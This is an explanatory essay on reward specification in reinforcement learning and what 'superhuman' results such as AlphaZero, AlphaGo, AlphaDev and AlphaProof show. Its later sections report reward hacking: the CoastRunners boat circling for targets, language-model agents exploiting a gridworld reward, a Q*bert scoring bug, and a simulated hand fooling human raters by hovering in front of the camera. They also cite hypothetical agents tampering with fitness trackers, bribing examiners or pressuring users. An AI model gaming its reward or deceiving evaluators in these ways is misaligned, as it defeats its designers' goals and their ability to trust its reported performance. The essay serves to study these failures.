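# What Superhuman Results in Reinforcement Learning Show About Reward Specification

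## Reward signals, benchmarks and the meaning of "superhuman"

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. Engineers write a rule that gives behaviour a numerical score, rather than showing the system the right move, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers call writing this rule reward specification, or reward design.

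Reinforcement learning has a long record in games. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) traces it from TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the early 1990s that lost a 40-game series to a former world champion by a single point, to AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. Engineers have since applied it to chip layout, code optimisation and mathematics, and people often call the results "superhuman". It is less clear what that label proves about the scoring rule, because a win over a person does not by itself show whether a system is better at the task people care about or only good at raising one particular number.

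### The learning loop and the return

A reinforcement learning problem consists of an agent, the system that learns, and an environment, everything the agent acts on. At each time step t, the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state Sₜ, and chooses an action Aₜ. The environment then produces a new state and a reward Rₜ₊₁, which is always a single number. In chess, the state is the position on the board, the action is a legal move, and the reward might be 1 for winning and 0 for everything else. The loop repeats until the game or task ends, and one such run is called an episode.

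The agent's policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability that it chooses action a in state s. Learning changes this policy. In one common family of methods, the algorithm raises the probability of actions that brought more reward than average and lowers the probability of those that brought less.

A good move may cost something now and pay off much later, so training aims at the return, the total of the rewards to come:

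Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + … = Σ γᵏRₜ₊ₖ₊₁, summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

Here Gₜ is the return from step t onwards, k is the delay in steps, Rₜ₊ₖ₊₁ is the reward that arrives after that delay, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 at k = 10 adds about 0.35 to the return. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives two reasons for discounting: distant rewards are less certain, and a factor below 1 keeps the return finite when a task never ends. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and infinite when γ is 1. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over all the chance events in the environment and the policy.

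The formula contains nothing about what the designer wanted. Some rewards do give a return that a person can interpret, and Knox gives two examples, both without discounting, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. If an agent in a maze receives −1 for every step until it reaches the goal, its return is the negative of the number of steps taken, and the best policy is the fastest one on average. If a player receives 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, the expected return is the probability of winning. Giving the maze agent +1 for each step towards the goal instead, which looks just as sensible, would let it increase its return indefinitely by walking back and forth without ever reaching the goal, because the return would count only the steps towards it.

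The reward hypothesis, a working assumption of the field, is that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) points out that this leaves open how to find the right reward.

Self-play is one of two training arrangements that recur among the record-setting systems. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as training in which agents play copies or past versions of themselves, so their opponents improve as they do. OpenAI Five, a system for the team video game Dota 2, played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that the older versions were included to keep the system from losing its ability to beat varied opponents.

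A verifier is a program or model that checks an output and assigns the reward. In the simplest case, as in *ReSyn* (2026), the reward is 1 for an answer the verifier judges correct and 0 otherwise. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a stage of language-model training that uses a verifier. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes typical checks, such as applying a rule to the final answer to a maths problem or running code against test cases.

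### Reward, score and true objective

People discussing these systems can easily confuse the reward, the test score and the true objective. The reward is the number the system receives in training. The test score is the number its makers report afterwards, often on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. The true objective is what the designers want done, whether or not anyone can measure it.

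A car journey shows how a reward and a test score can differ. In an example from Knox, a car earns +1 for each stretch of road it covers and −1 if it crashes. If the route has five stretches, we can compare three drives on this reward and on two possible test scores.

| Drive | Reward | Score A: stretches covered | Score B: safe arrivals | What people would prefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives safely | +5 | 5 | 1 | Best |
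| Stays parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | Middle |
| Crashes on the fifth stretch | +3 | 4 | 0 | Worst |

As long as the car always arrives, every column agrees and nobody has reason to suspect the reward. The crash exposes the fault, because it earns more reward than leaving the car parked. A team that tested the car by counting stretches covered would repeat the mistake. Counting safe arrivals gives the crash no credit, but a wrecked car and a parked car still get the same score.

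A reward with a heavier crash penalty can still favour dangerous driving. Suppose a safe arrival earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50, which puts the outcomes in the right order. Knox then considers a gamble with a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing. Its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward favours the gamble over staying parked. With these numbers, a system that maximises expected return would choose to drive whenever the risk of a crash was below one in six. Knox therefore requires a reward to rank gambles between outcomes, as well as the outcomes themselves, as the people affected would. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) explain that different measures of performance typically rank policies differently, so a learning algorithm that optimises the wrong measure ends up with behaviour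 its designers do not consider good.

The reward in the example is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the true objective, and the test score usually is too. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) describes a hypothetical system that is tested on a benchmark of film reviews and must classify each as favourable or not. The system identifies the film, looks up its average rating online and answers "positive" if the rating is high. It could score well without being able to read the tone of a text. Psychologists would say that the test lacks construct validity, meaning that it does not measure the ability it is supposed to measure.

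Reward and score can differ even when both come from the same points. Atari systems train on discounted points, while researchers report the undiscounted total (Fan, 2021, *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*). Sometimes researchers separate the two on purpose. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one verifier to give the training reward, then a panel of three stronger models to grade the same answers against the same criteria. The panel counts a criterion as met only when all three models agree, which makes it a stricter proxy for the true objective, but still a proxy. A gap between the two grades suggests reward hacking, in which a system raises its reward without serving that objective.

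How closely a proxy can match the true objective depends on the task. Programs can check mathematics, code and the retrieval of facts, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes, but they mostly cannot check open-ended helpfulness. For that, engineers train a second model on human judgements and use its output as the reward. The true objective is also seldom defined in advance. For *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025), five specialists proposed definitions separately, then rated them over three rounds, with at least 80% agreement required. Among other measures, the paper contrasts the share of people who click on something with the share who go on to buy. A business that wants sales can easily end up training for clicks.

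### What a superhuman claim compares

A claim that a system is superhuman is incomplete unless it specifies the measure, the baseline (the person or group the system outperformed) and the conditions of the comparison. Changing any of these can reverse the conclusion.

How much a claim of superhuman performance covers depends on what was measured. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) separates superhuman performance in a few narrow domains from superhuman general intelligence, and the results discussed here are of the first kind. Even a narrow claim can suggest more than the measure supports. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* accepts that GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, did better than most people on some professional exams, but denies that this made it fit to practise law. Exam scores predict competence in people, but nobody has shown that they do so in machines. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*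 (2026) adds that the party making the claim often picks the tasks too, which limits how far the result generalises, though it doesn't make the result false.

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* observes that writers use "super-human" to mean variously better than the average person, the average expert, the best individual or all of humanity working together. Among recent proposals, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) would compare systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, whereas *From AGI to ASI* sets the threshold for superintelligence at the best that a large, well-coordinated group of people could achieve. A system could easily meet the first standard and fall well short of the second. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) found a similar gap in Atari games, where the usual human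 baseline is far below the world records.

The conditions under which people are tested get the least attention, and a recent experiment measured how much they matter. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 153 people answer questions about pictures over 35,136 trials and gave 20 AI models the same questions. In some trials, people saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and read the question only afterwards. In others, they read the question first and looked at the picture for as long as they liked. Human accuracy was 66.9% in the first condition and 81.0% in the second. Of the same 20 models, 13 scored higher than people in the first condition and 6 in the second.

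Even the more generous condition did not measure the limit of human ability, because participants could not zoom in. They scored 60.6% on one benchmark of fine visual detail, compared with a published human score of nearly 99%, although the published score covers the full benchmark in its original format. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of this type and found that 52 gave no human score and only one stated a time limit for its human participants.

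Besides time, Canaan and colleagues list other conditions for a fair comparison in games, including whether both sides receive the same information, act through the same controls at the same speed, have practised equally and have similar computing power. Which conditions matter depends on the game. It hardly matters that a person placed AlphaGo's stones on the board, but a program that reads the exact health of every unit in a video game has an advantage over a player who must click on each one. Spectators also praise a human who calculates further ahead, but may call the same ability unfair in a machine. Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair contest would need an artificial opponent essentially equivalent to a human. Their argument weakens any unqualified claim of superhuman play, but not a claim that states its conditions.

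The number of tries allowed can matter as much as any of these. A solver that succeeds on one try in ten will succeed at least once in twenty independent tries about 88% of the time. If something such as a verifier can pick out the successful try, the same solver looks weak or strong depending on whether the rules allow one try or twenty.

Reporting standards have begun to include such details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on AI models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for the number of human participants, their qualifications and recruitment, the testing conditions and any important differences from the AI's test. Missing details weaken claims that humans are better as well as claims that AI is. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) found no real evidence that the language models of its day were superhuman, but added that no one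 could claim people were still better without properly designed comparisons.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human baselines have little to do with reaching superhuman ability, because systems that optimise well-defined objectives through self-play or large-scale search can surpass human performance without imitating anyone. This may be sound advice for engineers, but it assumes that the objective is well defined, and researchers disagree about whether it is.

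One view is that sufficient training on a reward that accurately measures a task will produce superhuman skill at that task. Another is that a system can reach a record score without doing what its designers wanted, because the reward is usually a proxy for the task. A third is that a high score does not establish what the system learned, since policies that earn the same reward in training may behave quite differently in situations that training never covered.

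## The view that a correct reward is enough to produce superhuman skill

The most optimistic view of these results holds that a single number can express what people want from a system, and that enough training on that number will produce whatever skills the task demands. Its best-known advocates are David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at the AI company DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, who formulated the reward hypothesis. Much of their evidence comes from board games, where the rules determine who wins.

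### When one number can express a goal

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out to find exactly when Sutton's hypothesis holds. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, a history being the full sequence of what an agent observes and does, and between gambles that lead to one history or another. They prove that a reward can reproduce those preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. Four of these are the standard axioms of rational choice, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced in the 1940s:

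- Completeness: given any two options, the person prefers one or rates them equal.
- Transitivity: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same flip between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

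Preferences that meet these four conditions give every history a numerical value, but working out the value may require a record of everything that has happened so far. The fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, removes that need. It requires that putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor that depends only on the step. The value of a history then splits into rewards:

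u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here h is a history, t is a step placed in front of it, u is the value, and r and γ are the reward and discount factor for that step. If γ is the same for every step, applying the rule repeatedly gives the discounted return.

A preference for winning at chess meets all five conditions, but some human goals do not. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the hypothesis excludes goals that people cannot compare. If someone can neither rank justice against mercy nor call them equal, their preferences are incomplete, and no reward can reproduce them. Even where the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that a suitable reward exists. Bowling and colleagues also give an efficient procedure for constructing that reward, but it needs the preferences as input, and for most tasks outside games nobody has written them down.

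### How one goal could produce many abilities

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) hypothesises that intelligence and its associated abilities all serve the maximisation of reward by an agent in a complicated world. For example, a squirrel that keeps its hunger as low as possible has to recognise good nuts, handle them, remember where it buried them and bluff rivals who might steal them. Nobody has to reward these abilities separately, because the squirrel would go hungry without them.

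*Reward is enough* claims that an ordinary goal in a rich environment produces abilities that the reward does not specify. This is stronger than the obvious claim that a designer could produce almost any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour. The paper also conjectures that powerful agents learning by trial and error will acquire these abilities in practice. It does not guarantee how much experience they would need, and it accepts that someone could construct environments in which learning fails. These concessions are reasonable, but they make the conjecture hard to refute, since its defenders can always attribute a failure to too little experience or a weak algorithm.

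*Reward is enough* argues that intelligence could emerge from many different rewards. Its example is an agent that receives +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, the agent might have to learn about tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and eventually build a corporation. If a pointless reward can produce such impressive abilities, then superhuman ability does not show that the designers chose the right reward. The optimistic view therefore needs a separate reason to think that the reward is correct.

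*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a published reply to Silver and colleagues, disputes their reliance on a single number. They prefer to combine several objectives into one reward, and treat methods that keep the objectives separate as solutions to special cases. This dispute hardly arises in board games, because a player has only one objective.

### How AlphaZero learned from wins and losses

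AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), is the main example in *Reward is enough*. Earlier researchers had divided Go into openings, local shapes, tactics and endgames, and given each its own objective. AlphaZero's reward was zero until the end of the game and then depended only on the result. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) explains how AlphaZero learned to choose good moves from that reward.

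The program's neural network takes a board position s and produces two outputs, (p, v) = f_θ(s). The output p gives a probability for each move, and v estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network's adjustable settings, θ, start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

Before each move, the program runs many simulations from the current position. In each simulation it favours moves that it has seldom tried, that the network rates as probable and that have led to positions with high estimated values. It then converts the number of times it tried each move into a new set of probabilities, π. These are usually better than p, because they reflect what could happen several moves later.

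The program plays a whole game against itself in this way, choosing the moves for both sides from π. At the end, the rules of the game determine the outcome z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training then adjusts θ to reduce a quantity called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts. If the network estimated a position at 0.4 and the player went on to lose, this term is (−1 − 0.4)² = 1.96. If the player had won, it would be 0.36. The second term is smallest when p matches π, so the network learns to immediately suggest the moves it previously found only by searching. The third term discourages large settings, and c controls how strongly. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which produce better games to learn from, and the cycle repeats.

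The result of the game trains the value estimates, which guide the search, and the search trains the move probabilities. A reward at the end of a game can therefore improve the opening without a person judging any individual move.

Training ran for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, about 2.9 billion in total, and used 5,000 specialised processors to generate the games. The finished programs played matches against strong specialist programs, with three hours per game and an extra 15 seconds per move.

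| Game | Training time | Opponent | AlphaZero's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish, 2016 computer champion | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo, 2017 computer champion | Won 91.2% of games |
| Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program | Won 61% of games |

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described an earlier 100-game chess match in which AlphaZero did not lose a game, but the programs had exactly one minute for every move. The later match let each program spend more time on difficult positions. AlphaZero also won when games began from common human openings, and when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. It examined about 60,000 chess positions per second against Stockfish's 60 million, so calculating speed does not explain its success.

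All these opponents were programs, so the claim of superhuman strength depends on how those programs compare with people. Chess programs had been stronger than people since soon after Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. In Go, AlphaZero needed 30 hours of training to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. The AlphaGo Zero in the table was not the strongest version, because DeepMind eventually trained that program for more than four times as many steps. Later attacks on Go programs also showed that a high win rate against a few strong opponents does not guarantee success against every opponent.

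*Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game player could be both general and strong. DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, using the same method and nearly all the same settings. This supports the view that a correct reward is enough, since DeepMind only had to change the rules and the outcome they reward to produce a different set of skills.

Even in a board game like chess, someone had to decide what a draw was worth. With values of −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win, a guaranteed draw is as good as an even chance of winning or losing. Football leagues award three points for a win, one for a draw and none for a loss, which would make the gamble worth 1.5 points on average and the draw only 1. A program trained on football's scoring should therefore take more risks in level positions, even though the rules for moving the pieces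 would be the same.

### Why AlphaGo gave up points

AlphaGo shows how closely play can follow a reward. It first learned to predict the moves of human experts. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) reports that self-play then shifted AlphaGo's policy towards "the correct goal of winning games". In Go, a win by 20 points counts no more than a win by half a point.

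Suppose one move gives a 90% chance of winning by 20 points and a 10% chance of losing by 10, and another gives a 95% chance of winning by half a point and a 5% chance of losing by 10. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the expected rewards are 0.8 and 0.9, so the second move is better. If the reward were the margin in points, the expected rewards would be 17 and roughly zero, and the first move would be far better.

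AlphaGo's games fit this pattern. In its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played moves that gave up points, which commentators found strange. According to *alphago lsd* (2016), it did so because game programs maximise their chance of victory. In 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis attributed the narrow result to the low priority AlphaGo gives to large margins (Tom's Hardware, *'AlphaGo' AI Scores Narrow Win Against Ke Jie, World's Top 'Go' Player*).

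A spectator who judged strength by the margin would have underestimated AlphaGo. Okun, who reported from the event, describes a similar problem with handicap stones, the extra stones a weaker player receives at the start. Professionals suggested that a version of AlphaGo with a three-stone advantage might play slowly and let its opponent catch up. A handicap match between two versions could then misrepresent the difference in their strength.

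The same reward gives a program no reason to lose by a smaller margin. AlphaGo lost its fourth game against Lee Sedol, and Kierulf (2016) observes in *Wishful Thinking* that its play collapsed once its chance of winning fell. It made threats that lost points and that Lee could easily refute. The reward explains why the lost points did not matter, but it cannot explain the whole collapse, because an easily refuted threat does not improve the chance of winning either. Some of those moves were probably mistakes. A program can therefore pursue its reward well in familiar positions and still miss the best way to earn it in others.

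### Tasks that a program can check exactly

Outside games, the view that a correct reward is enough works best where a program can check the result. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz et al., 2023) describes DeepMind's AlphaDev, which applied an AlphaZero-style method to sorting data. AlphaDev treated writing a sorting routine as a single-player game in which each move adds one low-level processor instruction. The reward depended on whether the routine sorted its test inputs correctly and on how fast it ran, with the number of instructions used in place of measured speed in some cases.

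AlphaDev's routine for sorting three numbers took 17 instructions, one fewer than the human benchmark. Its routine for five took 42 instead of 46, and its routine for four matched the benchmark at 28. When DeepMind added the new routines to a widely used C++ library, sorting became up to 70% faster for short sequences but only about 1.7% faster for sequences of more than 250,000 items. People tend to remember the larger figure, which applies only to very small sorting jobs, though programs perform these in enormous numbers.

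AlphaDev's reward combines correctness and speed, and correctness can be checked more completely. Five numbers have only 541 possible relative orders, counting ties. If a short routine only compares and moves the numbers, a computer can confirm that it always sorts them correctly by testing every order. Speed also depends on the processor, the data and the surrounding program, so tests can establish that a routine is faster only for the machines and inputs tested.

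Mathematics allows a stricter check. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the axioms and what comes before. A training program can use that acceptance as a reward. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes how DeepMind's AlphaProof did this. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated some 100 million more through reinforcement learning with a formal proving system. In 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

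AI systems have since gone well beyond competition problems. Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026, both with versions for Lean. The conjecture had been open since the late 1970s. In *VP ≠ VNP*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (November 2026) called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". The theorem states that, over ordinary numbers, no method can compute the permanent of a square table of numbers with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the table. The permanent is calculated in almost the same way as the determinant, but without the minus signs.

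A proof that Lean accepts is valid no matter how the system that wrote it learned mathematics. The proof of VP ≠ VNP is therefore excellent evidence that exact checking can certify work beyond what people had managed. It is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning produced the skill. AlphaProof is a better example of that because its training method is known.

With a proof checker such as Lean, the theorem statement becomes the specification. The checker confirms that the proof establishes the statement as written, but people must still decide whether the statement expresses what they meant. That requires reading the theorem and its definitions, which is usually much easier than checking a long proof. A formal statement of VP ≠ VNP, for example, would describe a different problem if it used the wrong number system. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent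 equals the determinant, which is easy to compute. A statement can also be empty. If it assumes that some natural number is less than zero, a valid proof can derive any conclusion.

### Rewards from the everyday world

Silver and Sutton want to extend this approach to tasks without exact rules. They acknowledge that earlier systems mastered closed problems with precisely defined rewards but did not carry over to open-ended ones. They also think learning from people limits how good a system can become. If an expert scores a system's proposals before anyone tries them, the system cannot discover a strategy that the expert underrates.

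Silver and Sutton's remedy is the grounded reward, a signal that comes from the consequences of an action. For a cake recipe, the reward would come from someone who had eaten the cake, rather than from an expert who had only read the recipe. Grounded rewards could also come from exam results, energy consumption or carbon dioxide levels. Silver and Sutton suggest using a second neural network to select and combine such measurements to reflect what a person wants. If a user asked for help with fitness, this network might calculate a reward from heart rate, sleep and steps taken. It would then learn to choose better combinations from feedback on how satisfied the user was.

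They compare this with the way people set goals for one another and revise them when someone exploits them. They expect trial and error to correct many faulty rewards, but accept that it cannot guarantee that a reward will perfectly match what people want.

### Byrnes's objections

In *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes disputes the view that a correct reward is enough. He argues that some useful behaviour cannot be learned from any feasible single reward. For example, rewarding a young bird for singing well helps it choose the right notes. But the bird also has to choose between practising and looking for food, and the same reward would discourage practice when the bird sings badly and needs it most. Rewarding improvement instead would discourage a slow learner from practising just when it needed more practice. According to Byrnes, the brain evolved to solve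 this problem by sending different reward signals to its different parts.

A defender could reply that the return already includes future rewards. If a bird were rewarded only for singing well to a mate, practice would increase its return later without being rewarding in itself, just as a quiet opening move helps win a chess game. This answers the objection in principle, but in practice the bird would have to learn that months of bad singing lead to one distant reward. It has only one youth to learn this, while AlphaZero had billions of positions to learn from.

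Byrnes also argues that a single reward should not train every part of a system. For example, a camper might wake to a scuttling sound, open his eyes and see a huge spider. If his whole brain changed to make that bad experience less likely, he might avoid camping, but he might also learn to keep his eyes shut or stop recognising spiders. The parts of the brain that form beliefs need to be accurate, even when the truth is unpleasant.

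AlphaZero supports Byrnes on this point. Its loss formula trains the value estimate v to match the result of the game, not to be as high as possible. A network trained to produce high values would rate every position as a win and be useless to the search. But this is not a strong objection to *Reward is enough*, which allows an agent to use prediction and other intermediate goals in order to maximise reward. Byrnes anticipates this answer and says he has no objection if that is all the paper means. That leaves the more modest claim that a single reward can define success, but the learning algorithm needs other training signals to achieve it.

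Byrnes's more serious objection, in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), is that the reward itself may be incorrect. If a fitness reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, a capable agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If another reward depends on a Spanish exam, the agent could bribe the examiner. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward gives the agent a reason to pressure the user into reporting satisfaction. Byrnes sees little benefit in a network that chooses among many possible rewards if a powerful agent could exploit every one of them.

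Board games give an agent almost no way to tamper with its reward. AlphaZero could act only by making legal moves, and no legal move changes the rules or how the game is scored. It could also play millions of games in simulation without harming anyone. We can learn little from success under these conditions about an agent that has access to the instruments that measure its reward.

Elsewhere, Byrnes attributes much of the success of reinforcement learning to engineers who train a system, notice that it is doing something they did not intend, change the reward and train it again. He expects this to keep working for some time, then to fail once systems can foresee the changes and plan around them. That prediction concerns agents far more capable than AlphaZero, and his examples only illustrate it. Even for existing systems, though, the published reward behind a record result may be the last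 of several attempts, in which case the success owes as much to the people who corrected the reward as to the original specification.

In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver says that he does not claim to have the answers and that making such systems safe will take an enormous amount of research. His view is most defensible for tasks where the rule that issues the reward also defines success. A program that forces checkmate has won the game, and a valid proof of the right statement solves the problem, so Byrnes's examples of cheating do not apply as long as the checker is sound. No comparable rule exists for deciding whether someone has become fitter, and the proposal in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* depends on finding an adequate substitute.

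## The view that a record score can miss the intended task

When no rule defines success exactly, engineers have to reward a proxy, and a system can set a record on it without doing the intended task. People who hold this view accept that reinforcement learning is powerful, and argue that a powerful learner will find whatever earns the most reward, including behaviour its designers would have ruled out if they had thought of it.

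### The boat that circled for targets

The best-known example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the goal to be finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) says the company included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games because it assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to hit them just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

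OpenAI gives no details about the human players, but such details would matter little, because the agent scored more than anyone could by completing the course normally. The 20% margin shows that circling earned more points than whatever the people were doing, but it isn't evidence that the agent was better at racing.

An invented example shows why finishing may not pay. Suppose circling earns 10 points every 5 steps and can go on forever. Racing earns 10 points every 10 steps for 60 steps, plus a bonus of 100 at the finish, and then the episode ends. With a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are:

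Circling: 10 × (0.99⁵ + 0.99¹⁰ + 0.99¹⁵ + …) ≈ 194

Racing: 10 × (0.99¹⁰ + 0.99²⁰ + … + 0.99⁶⁰) + 100 × 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 43 + 55 = 98

Circling yields about twice as much as finishing. A bonus 60 steps away keeps about 55% of its value, so it would have to exceed about 276 for finishing to yield more. With a discount factor of 0.9, circling yields only about 14, but the distant bonus keeps less than 0.2% of its value and would have to exceed about 5,000.

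Episode length also affects which behaviour earns more. If we remove the discount and stop every episode after 60 steps, circling earns 120 points and racing earns 160. If episodes last longer than 80 steps, circling earns more again. The same points can therefore favour either behaviour, depending on settings that engineers often choose just to make learning easier.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, treat the boat as a case of badly designed reward shaping, in which intermediate rewards meant to guide learning also change which policy is best. Engineers can avoid this by giving each point on the course a value that rises towards the finish and rewarding only the change in that value. A boat that circled would then lose on the way back whatever it gained on the way out.

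### The same race on a grid

CoastRunners had no separate measure of how well the agent raced. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a tiny version of the problem that includes one. A boat moves one square at a time around a ring of eight squares, four of which have arrows pointing clockwise. The agent loses 1 point for every step and gains 3 for entering an arrow square in the direction of the arrow. A second score, which the agent never receives, measures clockwise progress around the ring.

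A full lap takes eight steps and earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points. Stepping off an arrow square and back onto it takes two steps and earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, so a boat that goes back and forth for eight steps also earns 4 points while making no progress.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models on a text version of this race. They trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward, and all four ended up going back and forth on one arrow square. The two largest earned a reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training on the race, earning a reward of 24 and a hidden score of 48. Someone who saw only the rewards would have thought these three models almost equally good.

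Leike and colleagues ask how an agent is supposed to know that going back and forth is not as valid as driving around the track. Çağatan and Zhao tested one answer by instructing another large model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, still less than half of what Qwen3-235B-Thinking achieved with no description of the task. Some of the original failure therefore came from missing information and some from lack of ability.

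*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) describes ten agents that learned to race properly in this grid when trained with the hidden score as their reward, so the learning method is not the main problem. An agent trained only on the arrow reward discovers the exploit by itself.

### A million points from a bug

In CoastRunners, the scoring worked as its programmers had written it. A score can also mislead because the game's code contains a mistake. In the Atari game Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing their colour and avoiding enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolution strategy to train neural networks to play it. In each round, the algorithm made 798 randomly altered copies of a network, let every copy play, and combined the alterations of the 50 highest scorers. Standard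 reinforcement learning instead tries to work out which actions earned the reward, but the game score has the same role in both methods.

One network completed the first level and then hopped about, seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the second level, the cubes started to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why. The trick often failed, and the same network scored poorly in 22 of 30 test games. Their best training run averaged 263,242 points with a standard deviation of 433,050, which is what eight games near a million and 22 low scores would produce. The other two runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137. The highest average is a poor guide to how the network would do in a typical game, and an even poorer guide to whether it could complete the second level.

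Another network found a loop that did not rely on this kind of bug. It waited until an enemy was beside it, then jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed. The network lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points to gain a new one, so it could repeat the cycle instead of completing the level.

Human players could also do some of this. In a forum discussion started by mckafka99 (2018), one player reported reproducing the bug on a real console by pausing for a split second at the end of the level and then moving. Another remembered triggering it by accident without noticing the extra points, and described two ways to score endlessly by luring an enemy off the pyramid. If these reports are right, the bug was in the game itself, not in the software researchers used to run it. A human baseline that included such tricks could have been far higher.

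### DeepMind's catalogue

Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind call reward hacking "specification gaming". By 2020 they had collected about 60 examples from existing lists and other researchers. AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence* gives a later count of over 70, and Krakovna considers the evidence for specification gaming strong.

In one example, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching the block. Picking the block up and placing it accurately is fairly difficult, so the agent flipped it upside down, which also raised the bottom face. The designers could have required the top face to be above the bottom face and the two blocks to be aligned, but such conditions are easy to overlook until an agent violates them.

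Rewards based on human judgement can also miss the intended task. In another example, people rewarded a simulated hand for grasping an object, and the hand learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding it. A third agent, a simulated robot meant to walk, exploited a flaw in the simulated physics by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues point out that designers also make false assumptions outside simulations, about real roads and factories. For example, someone designing a system to direct traffic might assume that the routing software has no security holes.

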